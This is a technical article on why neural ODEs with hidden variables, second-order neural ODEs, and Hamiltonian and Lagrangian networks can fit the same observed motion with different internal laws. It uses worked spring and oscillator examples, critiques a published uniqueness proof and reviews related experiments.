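With hidden variables, infinitely many functions can produce the same motion. Physicists use the term gauge freedom for a change to a model's internal functions that leaves every observable prediction the same, and Norcliffe and colleagues describe their result as a gauge symmetry.

How much the condition restricts $\varphi$ depends on how the model sets its hidden starting value $a_0$. Dupont and colleagues start every hidden variable at zero, so $\varphi$ has to be zero at the starting position of every recording, and each recording from a new position narrows the choice. But some models use a second network to set $a_0$ for each recording. That network can adjust $a_0$ to restore the right velocity, so $\varphi$ doesn't have to be zero anywhere. Even recording positions from every possible start would then not determine $\varphi$. This agrees with the theorem of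 Loman and colleagues that a neural ODE is identifiable only if its full state is observed.

When $F = a$, the new hidden variable is $v - \varphi(x)$, the velocity minus a function of position. More generally, one can replace $a$ with any smooth function of $a$ and $x$ that is invertible in $a$, and rewrite the equations to match. Some models also learn how to convert their internal variables into observations. For such models, *Learning Individual Dynamics from Sparse Cross-Sectional Snapshots* (2026) proves that any smooth, invertible change of all the internal variables yields another differential equation with the same reconstructed data.

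### Two systems for one sine wave

Take a spring with $\ddot x = -x$, released from $x = 0$ at velocity 1, so that $x = \sin t$. Start the hidden variable at $a = 1$ and compare

$$\dot x = a, \quad \dot a = -x \qquad\text{with}\qquad \dot x = a + 2x, \quad \dot a = -5x - 2a.$$

The system on the right comes from the one on the left by adding $\varphi = 2x$, which is zero at the start. Differentiating its first equation confirms that the position obeys the same law:

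$$\ddot x = \dot a + 2\dot x = (-5x - 2a) + 2(a + 2x) = -x.$$

The starting velocity is $1 + 2 \cdot 0 = 1$, so both systems give $x = \sin t$. The hidden variable is $\cos t$ on the left and $\cos t - 2\sin t$ on the right.

On the left, $a$ is the velocity and $\dot a = -x$ is the law. Someone who also took $a$ for the velocity on the right would report an acceleration of $-5x - 2v$, which describes a spring five times as stiff, with heavy drag. A mass on such a spring, started the same way, would follow $x = \tfrac12 e^{-t}\sin 2t$. It would never get past $x = 0.26$ and would be back at zero at $t = \pi/2$, when the recorded mass is at its furthest point, $x = 1$.

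Most misreadings would be harder to notice. Adding $\varphi = kx$ for any number $k$ gives

$$\dot a = -(1 + k^2)\,x - k\,a.$$

With $k = 0.1$, the apparent law describes a spring of stiffness 1.01 with a drag coefficient of 0.1, and a physicist could easily mistake the drag for slight friction. A nonlinear $\varphi$ produces nonlinear artefacts. For example, $\varphi = x^2$ gives $\dot a = -x - 2x^3 - 2xa$, which looks like a spring that stiffens as it stretches.

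### A free constant in a trained model

Norcliffe and colleagues found an example of this freedom in a trained network. They trained one ANODE, with a single hidden variable starting at zero, on two damped oscillations, $x = e^{-\gamma t}\sin\omega t$ and $x = e^{-\gamma t}\cos\omega t$. The same equations had to produce both. The model fitted them by approximating

$$\dot x = Ca - (\omega + \gamma)x + \omega,$$

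$$\dot a = (\omega - \gamma)a - \frac{1}{C}\left(2\omega^2 x + \gamma\omega - \omega^2\right).$$

Setting $a = 0$ in the upper equation gives the starting velocities. They are $\omega$ for the recording that starts at $x = 0$ and $-\gamma$ for the one that starts at $x = 1$, as they should be. To find the acceleration, differentiate the upper equation, insert $\dot a$ from the lower one, and replace $Ca$ with $\dot x + (\omega + \gamma)x - \omega$. The constant $C$ cancels and leaves the true law,

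$$\ddot x = -(\omega^2 + \gamma^2)\,x - 2\gamma\,\dot x.$$

Every finite, non-zero $C$ therefore fits the data. It only sets the scale of the hidden variable, so doubling $C$ halves $a$.

In the experiment, $\omega$ was 1 and $\gamma$ was 0.1667, and the trained model's hidden paths lay close to those for $C = 1.2$. These values make the lower equation roughly $\dot a = 0.83a - 1.67x + 0.69$. If we read this as a force law, the drag term has the wrong sign and would push the mass in the direction it is already moving, although the actual oscillations die away.

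The two recordings require $\varphi$ to be zero at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. The only straight line that does this is zero itself, so only $C$ remains free in a model restricted to linear equations. A more flexible network can still add any multiple of $x(1 - x)$. The fixed hidden start also prevents the model from fitting $\sin\omega t$ and $-\sin\omega t$ together, as Norcliffe and colleagues note, because both start at $x = 0$ and the model has only one starting velocity for that position.

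### What training reaches

Norcliffe and colleagues next compared the ANODE with their second-order neural ODE (SONODE), which has $\dot x = v$ built in. The data came from a point moving in a plane, with accelerations of $-1.01x - 0.2\dot x$ in one direction and $-1.53y - 0.6\dot y$ in the other. The ANODE had two hidden variables, and both models received the correct starting velocity. The paper shows two runs of each model from different random starting weights, and all four matched the visible path. The ANODE's hidden variables differed widely from the true velocity in both runs, and also from one run to the other. The SONODE had the true velocity both times, because a model with $\dot x = v$ that gets the position right at every moment must also get the velocity right.

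Proposition 5.2 shows that infinitely many functions with zero loss exist. Its proof is pure algebra and does not involve training, so it doesn't show which of these functions training reaches, or how often. Norcliffe and colleagues report that the ANODE learned a different hidden path from each random start, but they show only two, and one NeurIPS reviewer of their paper called its experiments "quite small".

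*Recognition Models to Learn Dynamics from Partial Observations with Neural ODEs* (Buisson-Fenet, Morgenthaler and colleagues, 2022) simulated a frictionless oscillator and trained ten models of each design on 20 three-second recordings of noisy positions alone. An unrestricted neural ODE fitted the positions but represented the hidden part of the state in a coordinate other than velocity. A design that fixed $\dot x = v$ and derived the force from a learned energy function had the velocity as its hidden variable. When both designs used the same method to estimate the hidden starting value, each had a median error of 0.036 in forecasting position, so this error did not show which design had recovered the velocity.

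Loman and colleagues tested a model in which part of the hidden structure was known. Two quantities stimulate each other and decay:

$$\dot X_1 = f(X_2) - cX_1, \qquad \dot X_2 = X_1 - dX_2.$$

The function $f$ and the decay rates $c$ and $d$ are unknown. If only $X_2$ is measured, then $X_1$ is the hidden variable, and changing $d$ amounts to adding a linear $\varphi$. The data determine $c + d$ and $f(X_2) - cd\,X_2$, but not $f$ itself. The true rates were 0.8 and 0.3, but rates of 0.6 and 0.5 fit equally well if we add $0.06X_2$ to $f$.

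Loman and colleagues fitted this model repeatedly to simulated data from eight starting points. Their 25 best fits included a wide range of functions, most of them close to the true $f$ plus a linear term, as expected from the algebra. The fitted models also predicted $X_1$ wrongly. When the researchers measured $X_1$ instead, the best fits agreed on the true function. They also prove that measuring only $X_2$ is enough if the starting values of both quantities are known. Known starting values fix the starting velocity, which restores the condition $\varphi(x_0) = 0$. If $x_0$ is not zero, a linear $\varphi$ can meet this condition only by being zero everywhere.

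These runs show that training can reach many members of a family, but they do not measure how likely each one is. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained on other tasks also reached different solutions from different starting weights, but that the variety came from a few underlying mechanisms.

A preference for small weights would narrow the choice of equations, but it wouldn't necessarily make the hidden variable equal to the velocity. Suppose a linear model fits the spring with $\ddot x = -4x$, its hidden variable can start at any value, and training adds a penalty equal to the sum of the squared coefficients. The usual equations, $\dot x = a$ and $\dot a = -4x$, have a penalty of $1 + 16 = 17$. The lowest possible penalty is 8, for $\dot x = 2a$ and $\dot a = -2x$ (or the same equations with both signs reversed).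 The hidden variable is then half the velocity, and someone who read $\dot a = -2x$ as the force law would get half the true stiffness.

### Undoing the freedom

The freedom in $\varphi$ does not prevent someone from recovering the law, provided they avoid reading $G$ as the acceleration. They can instead compute the acceleration that the model gives to the visible variable,

$$\ddot x = F_x F + F_a G,$$

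and the velocity, $v = F(x, a)$. If each value of $a$ gives a different velocity at a given position, they can solve for $a$ in terms of $x$ and $v$ and substitute it. The result is an acceleration that depends only on position and velocity, and it is the same for every choice of $\varphi$ and $C$. For the two sine-wave systems, the calculation gives $-x$ both times.

For linear equations, two numbers contain everything that survives. If $\dot x = px + qa$ and $\dot a = rx + sa$, eliminating $a$ gives

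$$\ddot x = (p + s)\,\dot x - (ps - qr)\,x.$$

Loman and colleagues carry out this elimination and conclude that measurements of $x$ determine only $p + s$ and $ps - qr$, not the four coefficients individually. Both sine-wave systems have $p + s = 0$ and $ps - qr = 1$.

Norcliffe and colleagues conclude that ANODEs might not suit scientific work in which physical interpretation matters. The elimination narrows that warning. A plot of the hidden equation is meaningless without the visible one, but together the two equations contain the acceleration. Whether the recovered acceleration is the true law depends on three further things:

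- The data constrain it only at the states that the recordings pass through. Eliminating the hidden variable does not remove a spurious term that is zero at all of them.
- The calculation uses the slopes of a network that training fitted only through its solutions. A ripple in $F$ with a height of 0.01 and a wavelength of 0.1 barely affects the velocity but changes the slope $F_x$ by up to 0.63.
- The model must not have more hidden variables than the velocity requires. Otherwise, the same position and velocity can occur with different accelerations, and the model contains no second-order law to extract.

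Different sets of equations can produce the same motion even when the hidden variable can be calculated from the observations. *Observable Neural ODEs for Identifiable Causal Forecasting in Continuous Time* (2026) restricts the form of the hidden equations so that the observed history determines the hidden state. The observed history already determines $a$ in both sine-wave systems, since $a$ is $\dot x$ in one and $\dot x - 2x$ in the other.

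### When the hidden variable is a separate object

Hidden velocities are easier to handle than hidden variables that belong to another object, because the visible motion determines the velocities. Meltzer, Eidnes and Stasik (2026), in *Learning partially observed systems with neural Hamiltonian ordinary differential equations*, simulated three masses joined by nonlinear springs and trained models on recordings of only two of them. They gave each model the true starting state of all three masses and trained it from ten random sets of weights. Over a period as long as the training recordings, a plain neural ODE had a median squared error of about $9 \times 10^{-7}$ for the visible masses and 0.039 for the hidden one, roughly 40,000 times as large. Over a period 20 times as long, the error for the visible masses rose to about 14, so the learned equations were not exactly equivalent to the true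 ones even for the visible motion.

Different hidden positions can also produce exactly the same visible motion. In a simpler system, one spring joins a wall to a visible mass, and a second joins that mass to a hidden one. Meltzer and colleagues show that the visible motion does not determine the hidden mass's position unless the rest length of the second spring is known. If that spring is 0.2 units longer at rest and the hidden mass sits 0.2 units further out, the stretch and all the forces are unchanged.

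The stiffnesses are also ambiguous, even for the spring attached to the wall. Let $u$ be the visible mass's displacement from its resting point, $m_1$ and $m_2$ the visible and hidden masses, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ the stiffnesses of the wall spring and the connecting spring. Eliminating the hidden mass gives a fourth-order equation:

$$\ddddot u + \left(\frac{k_1 + k_2}{m_1} + \frac{k_2}{m_2}\right)\ddot u + \frac{k_1 k_2}{m_1 m_2}\,u = 0.$$

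Meltzer and colleagues used stiffnesses of 3 and 5, a visible mass of 1 and a hidden mass of 1.2, which make the two coefficients 12.17 and 12.5. Stiffnesses of 5 and 4.67 with a hidden mass of 1.87 give the same coefficients. With a suitable hidden starting state, they also give the same visible motion, even though the wall spring is 67% stiffer. Here the elimination recovers the equation for the visible motion but not the individual forces. Measuring the wall spring's stiffness independently would determine the other spring's stiffness and the hidden mass.

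## Networks that learn acceleration directly

In an augmented neural ODE, the hidden variable can be almost any mixture of position and velocity. A second-order neural ODE (SONODE) prevents this by fixing $\dot x = v$, so the network learns only the acceleration. This is the simplest example of building part of a law into a network's architecture. Norcliffe and colleagues claim that only one function then fits, but their proof covers only the states the recorded motion passes through.

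### How the design works

A SONODE starts from a recorded position $x_0$. The starting velocity comes either from the data or from a small network $g$. A solver then follows

$$\dot x = v, \qquad \dot v = f(x, v, t), \qquad v(t_0) = g(x_0),$$

where $f$ is the main network. This is an augmented neural ODE in which half of the right-hand side is a copy of $v$, with no weights to train. Norcliffe and colleagues derived a training method specific to second-order equations, but proved that the ordinary method gives the same gradients with no more matrix multiplications, so they kept the ordinary one. *Dissecting Neural ODEs* (2020) proposed second-order models at about the same time, as a way to use fewer parameters.

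In the notation of the previous section, the design sets $F = a$. This rules out an added function $\varphi(x)$ or a free scale $C$, and $G$ must be the acceleration. A researcher can therefore plot the network's output as an acceleration without first eliminating a hidden variable.

The design also lets paths cross, so it can swap the points $-1$ and $1$, which a plain neural ODE cannot do. If the points start with velocities 2 and $-2$, they need no force to swap places, and they pass through each other at zero after half a time unit. Trained SONODEs learned these straight paths.

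### The uniqueness proof

Proposition 5.3 in the paper states that a SONODE can model the true dynamics with only one functional form. Norcliffe and colleagues infer that all global minima of its loss approximate the same acceleration function. Their proof supposes that two laws, $f$ and $\tilde f$, produce the same motion:

1. The positions are equal at every time, $x(t) = \tilde x(t)$.
2. Velocity is the limit of $[x(t + \delta) - x(t)]/\delta$ as $\delta$ shrinks. Both laws give the same positions, so they give the same velocities.
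3. The same argument, applied to the velocities, shows that the accelerations are equal at every time.
4. Hence $f(x(t), v(t), t) = \tilde f(x(t), v(t), t)$ for all $t$.
5. Hence $f = \tilde f$.

The argument is sound through step 4, but the equation there applies only to states on the path, and step 5 extends it to all states without a reason. In the earlier spring example, $\ddot x = -x$ and the recording is $x = \sin t$, so $v = \cos t$. On this path, $-x$ always equals $-\sin t$, and $x^2 + v^2 - 1$ is always zero. The three laws below therefore have zero loss on the recording, however long and precise it is.

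| Law | Acceleration at $x = 2$, $v = 0$ | Motion after release from rest at $x = 2$, $t = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\ddot x = -x$ | $-2$ | swings between 2 and $-2$ |
| $\ddot x = -\sin t$ | $-\sin t$, whatever the position | $x = 2 + \sin t - t$, which drifts away for ever |
| $\ddot x = -x + (x^2 + v^2 - 1)$ | $+1$ | moves outward and reaches infinity after about 1.3 time units |

All three have the form $\ddot x = f(x, v, t)$, so fixing $\dot x = v$ doesn't rule out any of them. None of the four NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Norcliffe and colleagues raised this problem. The paper's comparison of two training runs couldn't reveal it, because the comparison covered the SONODE's velocity along the recorded path and not its acceleration elsewhere.

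Sampling causes a separate difficulty because step 1 needs equal positions at every time. If a camera records a position every 0.2 time units, $\sin t$ and $\sin((1 + 10\pi)t)$ give identical recordings, because the faster wave completes exactly one extra cycle between frames. A spring about 1,051 times as stiff, with a much higher starting velocity, therefore fits the same frames. Recording velocity as well would distinguish the two springs.

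### Later versions of the argument

In *Structured Kolmogorov-Arnold Neural ODEs for Interpretable Learning and Symbolic Discovery*, Liu, Bacsa and colleagues (2025) prove a similar proposition for a model trained on accelerometer readings. They deal with sampling by assuming that the measured and predicted signals belong to a class with fewer dimensions than there are samples. They then show that the learned and true accelerations are equal at every time and conclude, as in step 5, that the model has recovered the governing function exactly.

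Their proof also starts both systems from the same displacement and velocity, although the proposition does not list this as a condition. With acceleration readings alone, it matters. One of their test systems is a Duffing oscillator, a spring that stiffens as it stretches, whose spring force per unit mass is $-1.5x - 10x^3$. If a model places the starting displacement 0.1 too high and keeps that offset throughout, the law

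$$0.16 - 1.8x + 3x^2 - 10x^3$$

gives exactly the same accelerations. It has a constant push and a quadratic term that the real spring lacks.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *SEGNO*, make a more careful claim for a second-order model of many interacting objects. They state only that some fitted acceleration function agrees with the true one along the path between two observed times. Their bound on the acceleration error also applies along the path, but it depends on how well the model predicts motion throughout a surrounding region, not just on the path.

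### What narrows the choice further

Step 5 becomes valid if the two laws give the same motion from every starting position and velocity, at every starting time. Any state can then be the start of a path, so the equality in step 4 holds there at the path's first moment. Loman and colleagues assume this kind of ideal data when they prove that a fully observed neural ODE is identifiable. One extra recording, such as a release from rest at $x = 2$, rules out both false laws in the table, but other false laws can still fit both paths.

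Restricting $f$ can remove the remaining ambiguity, but the restriction is itself an assumption. If the designer leaves time out of the inputs, the network cannot represent $-\sin t$. If $f$ has to be a linear function of position and velocity, a single sine wave determines it. Norcliffe and colleagues used a single linear layer in three of their experiments, described below, to extract coefficients. Any uniqueness in those experiments comes as much from the linear layer as from the second-order design.

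### The experiments of 2020

The 30 damped oscillations described earlier came closest to the data the proposition requires, because their spirals start at random points and pass through many combinations of position and velocity. The loss compared both positions and velocities. The SONODE trained fastest because the other two designs had to learn $\dot x = v$ from the data.

To test robustness to noise, Norcliffe and colleagues trained SONODEs and ANODEs on 50 points from the first ten seconds of $x = \sin t$. They added noise with a standard deviation between 0 and 0.7 and compared the forecasts with ten points from the next five seconds. The SONODEs extrapolated better, which the researchers attribute to the second-order constraint making the noise harder to fit. But the motion keeps going round the same circle, so the test covers new times but no new states, and all three laws in the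 table would forecast the motion perfectly.

The Silverbox is an electronic circuit built to behave like a Duffing oscillator. Its output voltage $V_2$ responds to an input voltage $V_1$ according to

$$\ddot V_2 = a\dot V_2 + bV_2 + cV_2^3 + dV_1.$$

After training on 1,000 time steps of a signal from a real device, the SONODE forecast the next 4,000 better than an ANODE with one hidden variable and captured the growth in the signal's amplitude. But the researchers gave every model the cubic term, so the experiment tests whether a SONODE can use a known form and provides no evidence that the network would have discovered that form by itself.

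On a Van der Pol oscillator, the ranking depended on which error one looks at. This system has a drag that changes sign with displacement, and the researchers drove it with a periodic force:

$$\ddot x + x = 8.53\,\dot x\,(1 - x^2) + 1.2\cos\frac{\pi t}{5}.$$

The models trained on the first 70 points and extrapolated to 200. The ANODE had the lower training loss, but its forecast diverged, and its test loss was much greater than the SONODE's. Norcliffe and colleagues suspect that the ANODE overfitted. They add that neither model learned the system particularly well, perhaps because it is chaotic. The single linear layer may be another reason, because it cannot produce $x^2\dot x$ unless that product is an input.

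The remaining data set came from an F-16 on the ground, with a shaker under its right wing. From the acceleration at the shaker, the models predicted the acceleration near the joint between the wing and its payload, again training on 1,000 time steps and forecasting 4,000. The ANODE did slightly better here. The researchers conjecture that the aircraft's vibration is higher than second order and that an unconstrained hidden variable can partly represent this. Even after seeing new experiments, one NeurIPS reviewer still worried that the second-order constraint could be limiting.

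### Later comparisons

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, tested the design more broadly while investigating why networks built on an energy function forecast so well. They added $\dot x = v$ to a plain neural ODE, making it second-order, and ran each model for 20 times the length of its training recordings. This change alone accounted for most of the energy-based networks' advantage on simulated pendulums. With drag added, the second-order model came close to a more elaborate energy-based design with many more parameters.

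The second-order model also clearly beat both the plain neural ODE and the energy-based network on simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Gruver and colleagues trained on 40,000 fragments of three states each and tested on 200 runs of 200 steps, taken from separate episodes. But the plain neural ODE did slightly better on a pendulum swinging among magnets and on a spinning rotor, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of training on such complex systems. These results support the claim that the constraint improves forecasts, but they don't show whether the learned acceleration is right at states far from the data.

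Liu, Bacsa and colleagues repeated some of the 2020 comparisons using accelerometer data. On a Van der Pol oscillator with milder parameters, the SONODE again forecast better than the ANODE, with a mean squared error of 3.7 against 21.6. On the Duffing oscillator, the ANODE failed to train when they added noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001, while the SONODE still trained. The SONODE also did better on the F-16 data, with an error of 0.53 against 0.71, reversing the 2020 result. But a linear formula based on past readings scored 0.51, so neither network had captured the vibration well, and their ranking is weak evidence about the order of the aircraft's dynamics.

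The Duffing experiment also shows that a SONODE can get velocity wrong when the recorded quantity is acceleration instead of position. A SONODE defines its second variable as the derivative of its first, so if the first has to match accelerometer readings, the second is the rate of change of acceleration, not velocity. In the noise-free experiment, the SONODE predicted acceleration with an error of 0.015, but the error was 9.5 when its second variable was treated as velocity. Liu, Bacsa and colleagues then kept displacement and velocity as the model's variables and compared the network's output, the acceleration, with the readings. With this setup and an ordinary network, the velocity error fell to 0.00045.

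### Choosing the wrong order

If the assumed order is too low, the model lacks part of the state. Slote and Fish (2026), in *Higher-Order Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Dynamics*, simulated an oscillator with hysteresis, so its force depends on its past motion as well as its present position and velocity. A memory variable $z$ carries that history. Their network scored only 0.24, where 1 is perfect, when it predicted acceleration from exact positions and velocities, but 0.99 when it used a window of recent positions. In this case, a researcher can tell from the poor fit that the model is missing part of the state.

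An order that is too high may produce no warning. Norcliffe and colleagues showed that a second-order model can represent any first-order law, and confirmed it by training on $x = e^{kt}$ with $k = 0.1667$, or about one sixth. The true law is $\dot x = kx$. Differentiating it gives $\ddot x = kv$, and since $v = kx$, every law of the form

$$\ddot x = s\,kv + (1 - s)\,k^2x$$

fits as well. With $s = 1$, it looks like a drag with the wrong sign. With $s = 0$, it looks like a spring that pushes outward. No amount of extra data can decide between them, because a first-order system fixes the velocity at each position, so recordings from every possible start still satisfy $v = kx$. Here the second-order structure creates an ambiguity that a first-order model would not have.

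Going from second to third order does the same. The spring $\ddot x = -x$ also satisfies

$$\dddot x = -\dot x + c\,(\ddot x + x)$$

for every $c$. With $c = 1$, an error of 0.001 in the starting acceleration grows until the position is wrong by about 11 after ten time units. This kind of growth may make third-order models hard to train. When Norcliffe and colleagues tried one on the F-16 data, as a reviewer had suggested, it did much worse than the SONODE and the ANODE. In all three repetitions, training settled on a solution at zero. The researchers suspect that the model avoided exponential growth by decaying instead, and suggest that rescaling time might help. The failure therefore leaves their conjecture about the aircraft's order undecided.

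Other methods can learn third-order laws. Slote and Fish trained their network to match estimated derivatives at each moment, without solving the equation over time, so small errors could not grow during training. They recovered a chaotic third-order law from recordings of $x$ alone, with coefficients within about 8% of the true values.

For the F-16, Liu, Bacsa and colleagues attribute the difficulty to hysteresis in the joint and add one hidden variable, $a_h$, to the second-order model:

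$$\dot x = v, \qquad \dot v = -kx - \alpha a_h - cv + \frac{u}{m}, \qquad \dot a_h = h(v, a_h).$$

Here $u$ is the input and $h$ is a learned function. This extension restores some of the freedom that the second-order design had removed. Doubling $a_h$, halving $\alpha$ and adjusting $h$ to match leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data cannot determine $\alpha$, the weight given to hysteresis in the force. Slote and Fish found a similar limit with their simulated oscillator. They recovered the memory variable almost exactly when they trained with its true values, but without those values their model matched only its shape.

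## Networks built on energy functions

A second-order neural ODE can use any acceleration function. In many physical systems, forces conserve energy, which allows far fewer functions. Researchers can build this restriction into a network by having it output one number for each state, such as an energy, and deriving the motion from that number with fixed equations. They can then inspect a single function, but whether it is the system's energy depends on the equations the designer chose and on who chose the coordinates.

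### Motion from one function

A Hamiltonian $H(q, p)$ is a function of positions $q$ and momenta $p$, and usually equals the total energy. Hamilton's equations turn it into motion:

$$\dot q = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \dot p = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}.$$

For the half-kilogram mass on its spring, momentum is $p = v/2$ and the energy is $H = x^2 + p^2$. Hamilton's equations give $\dot x = 2p = v$ and $\dot p = -2x$, which together give the familiar acceleration of $-4x$.

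Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, replaced $H$ with a network. The computer differentiates the network's output with respect to its inputs, and the loss compares these slopes with the recorded rates of change. Whatever function training arrives at, its value stays constant along the model's own motion, because

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = 0.$$

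The equations also preserve areas in the plane of position and momentum, so nearby states can never all converge on one point. They therefore cannot describe a damped spring, whose states all spiral into the centre.

Greydanus and colleagues trained a Hamiltonian network and an ordinary network on 25 noisy recordings of a frictionless spring, with 30 observations in each. The ordinary network, which output the rates of change directly, reached a similar loss, but its simulated trajectory slowly spiralled inward while the Hamiltonian network's stayed on its orbit. On readings from a real pendulum with slight friction, the Hamiltonian network roughly conserved energy even though the pendulum did not. Greydanus and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation, because friction needs a separate model.

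### What the data fix in a Hamiltonian

If two Hamiltonians use the same known positions and momenta and give the same motion at every state in a connected region, their slopes are equal throughout that region. They can therefore differ only by a constant. Greydanus and colleagues saw such an offset between their learned function and the true energy. It is harmless because only differences in energy affect the motion.

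The argument needs data that cover the region. For the single release from 1 cm, $H = 1$ throughout, and

$$\tilde H = H + k\,(H - 1)^2$$

fits for every $k$. Its slopes are those of $H$ multiplied by $1 + 2k(H-1)$, a factor that equals 1 on the recording. Elsewhere the mass follows the right ellipse at the wrong speed. With $k = 0.5$, a mass released from 2 cm, where $H = 4$, would oscillate four times too fast. The model would still conserve the true energy perfectly, so a check on energy conservation would not catch the mistake.

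Designers often remove this freedom by assuming that the Hamiltonian has the form $T(p) + V(x)$ and using one network for each part. Then $\dot x$ depends only on $p$, and $\dot p$ only on $x$. One swing passes through every value of $x$ and $p$ between $-1$ and $1$, so it determines both parts over those ranges, up to constants. The law then holds even at combinations of $x$ and $p$ that the mass never visited, but the data from that swing cannot be used to test the split.

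Real training also leaves small errors in the slopes that can accumulate. A constant slope error of 0.01 shifts the energy by 0.1 over a distance of 10. Gruver and colleagues point out that a learned Hamiltonian can therefore forecast well and still differ considerably from the true one.

### When the network chooses the coordinates

Hamilton's equations take this form only in canonical coordinates, meaning positions paired with the right momenta. If a recording contains positions alone, the network has to supply the momentum, and the freedom of hidden variables returns. One of the two systems that produced the same sine wave earlier was $\dot x = a + 2x$, $\dot a = -5x - 2a$. It has the Hamiltonian

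$$H = \tfrac12 a^2 + 2ax + \tfrac52 x^2.$$

Since $v = a + 2x$, this equals $\tfrac12 v^2 + \tfrac12 x^2$, which is the correct energy. But someone who mistook $a$ for the momentum would again misread the stiffness.

Even the size of the energy is uncertain. Doubling both the mass and the stiffness of a spring doubles its energy but leaves its motion unchanged, so recordings of the two springs' positions would be identical.

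Models trained on video must also learn a position coordinate. Greydanus and colleagues compressed images of a pendulum into two numbers and applied a Hamiltonian network to them. They added a term to the loss that pushed the second number toward the rate of change of the first. This constrains the momentum, but the position can still be a distorted version of the angle. *Forecasting Hamiltonian dynamics without canonical coordinates* (2020) puts an ordinary network before the Hamiltonian one to convert the observed coordinates, which adds the same kind of freedom in the choice of coordinates.

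Equivalent functions can also give different results in numerical simulations. For a class of systems with non-canonical coordinates, *Neural non-canonical Hamiltonian dynamics for long-time simulations* (2025) reports that training may produce any of a family of potentials that give the same motion when the equations are solved exactly. Some numerical solvers give poor results for certain members of this family, so the paper's method adds a penalty to keep the learned potential close to a chosen form.

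### Lagrangian networks

A Lagrangian $L(q, \dot q)$ depends on positions and velocities, which are often easier to measure than momenta. In simple mechanical systems it is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. The motion follows from the Euler–Lagrange equation,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \dot q} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial q}.$$

Cranmer, Greydanus and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Neural Networks*, expanded the left-hand side with the chain rule and solved for the acceleration. With one position, and subscripts for partial derivatives, the result is

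$$\ddot q = \frac{L_q - L_{qv}\,v}{L_{vv}}.$$

With several positions, $L_{vv}$ is a matrix and the division becomes multiplication by its inverse. The network outputs $L$, and the computer calculates its derivatives. Units like $r(u)$, which are made of straight-line pieces, are a poor choice because their second derivative is zero. Any motion from a Lagrangian without explicit time dependence conserves $E = vL_v - L$.

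Cranmer and colleagues trained a Lagrangian network and an ordinary one on the accelerations of a double pendulum at 600,000 random states. Their final losses were almost equal, at 0.073 and 0.074, but over 100 time steps the ordinary network's energy was off by an average of 8% of the maximum potential energy, compared with 0.4% for the Lagrangian network. For a particle moving near the speed of light, a Hamiltonian network failed when given velocity instead of the correct momentum, but the Lagrangian network succeeded. *Learning Schwarzschild Geodesic Motion with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same design, applying the acceleration formula to orbits around a black hole.

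The drawback of this convenience is that the data constrain the scalar $L$ less tightly. In the extreme case, a constant $L$ makes both sides of the Euler–Lagrange equation zero for every motion, so it is consistent with any data, as *Variational Learning of Euler-Lagrange Dynamics from Data* (2021) warns. A constant $L$ would therefore minimize a loss that only compares the two sides, so *Learning mechanical systems from real-world data using discrete forced Lagrangian dynamics* (2025) adds a penalty that keeps the matrix $L_{vv}$ invertible.

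Useful Lagrangians have freedom too. Offen (2024), in *Machine learning of continuous and discrete variational ODEs with convergence guarantee*, calls two of them equivalent if

$$\tilde L = \rho L + \frac{dF(q)}{dt} + c,$$

where $\rho$ and $c$ are constants, $\rho$ is not zero and $F$ is any smooth function of position. The equations of motion are the same apart from the factor $\rho$. The energy becomes $\rho E - c$, and the momentum $L_v$ gains the slope of $F$. For instance, adding $xv$ to the spring's Lagrangian introduces a term that mixes position and velocity without affecting the acceleration. *Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks With a Dissipative System* (2026) attributes a visible mismatch between a trained network's Lagrangian and the textbook one to this freedom. So a plot of $L$ can look wrong when the law is right.

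### Different energies for the same motion

Some pairs of Lagrangians, which Offen calls alternative Lagrangians, give the same motion without being equivalent in this sense. The simplest case is a free particle, which no force acts on. The acceleration formula gives $0/1 = 0$ for $L = v^2/2$ and $0/e^v = 0$ for $L = e^v$, so the velocity is constant in both cases. The conserved energies are $v^2/2$ and $(v-1)e^v$. Particles with velocities of $1$ and $-1$ both have an energy of 0.5 under the first Lagrangian, but they have energies of 0 and about $-0.74$ under the second. Offen notes that any function of velocity can serve as the Lagrangian for a free particle if its matrix of second derivatives is invertible everywhere.

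The ambiguity extends to systems with forces. Take a mass that oscillates in a plane with the same frequency in both directions, and consider

$$L_1 = \tfrac12(\dot x^2 + \dot y^2 - x^2 - y^2), \qquad L_2 = \dot x\dot y - xy.$$

The derivatives of $L_1$ with respect to $\dot x$ and $x$ are $\dot x$ and $-x$, so the Euler–Lagrange equation for $x$ is $\ddot x = -x$. Likewise, the equation for $y$ is $\ddot y = -y$.

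For $L_2$, the roles cross over:

1. The derivative with respect to $\dot x$ is $\dot y$, and the derivative with respect to $x$ is $-y$. The equation for $x$ therefore says $\ddot y = -y$.
2. The derivative with respect to $\dot y$ is $\dot x$, and the derivative with respect to $y$ is $-x$. The equation for $y$ therefore says $\ddot x = -x$.

Both Lagrangians give exactly the same motion from every starting state. Applying $E = \dot x L_{\dot x} + \dot y L_{\dot y} - L$ to each gives

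$$E_1 = \tfrac12(\dot x^2 + \dot y^2 + x^2 + y^2), \qquad E_2 = \dot x\dot y + xy.$$

Both stay constant. For $E_2$, the rate of change is $\ddot x\dot y + \dot x\ddot y + \dot x y + x\dot y$, and the terms cancel after substituting $\ddot x = -x$ and $\ddot y = -y$. But they are different quantities, since releases from rest at $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ both have $E_1 = 1$, while $E_2$ is $1$ for the first and $-1$ for the second. A Lagrangian network trained on perfect recordings from every possible start would have zero loss with either function. *Spectral separation of variables from equivalent Lagrangian systems* (2026) considers a general form with an arbitrary invertible symmetric matrix in the kinetic term. For this oscillator, three numbers define the matrix, and every choice that keeps it invertible gives a Lagrangian.

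The Hamiltonian is still unique, up to a constant, for a given choice of momenta. The momentum that belongs to $x$ is $\dot x$ under $L_1$ and $\dot y$ under $L_2$, so the two Hamiltonians use different canonical coordinates.

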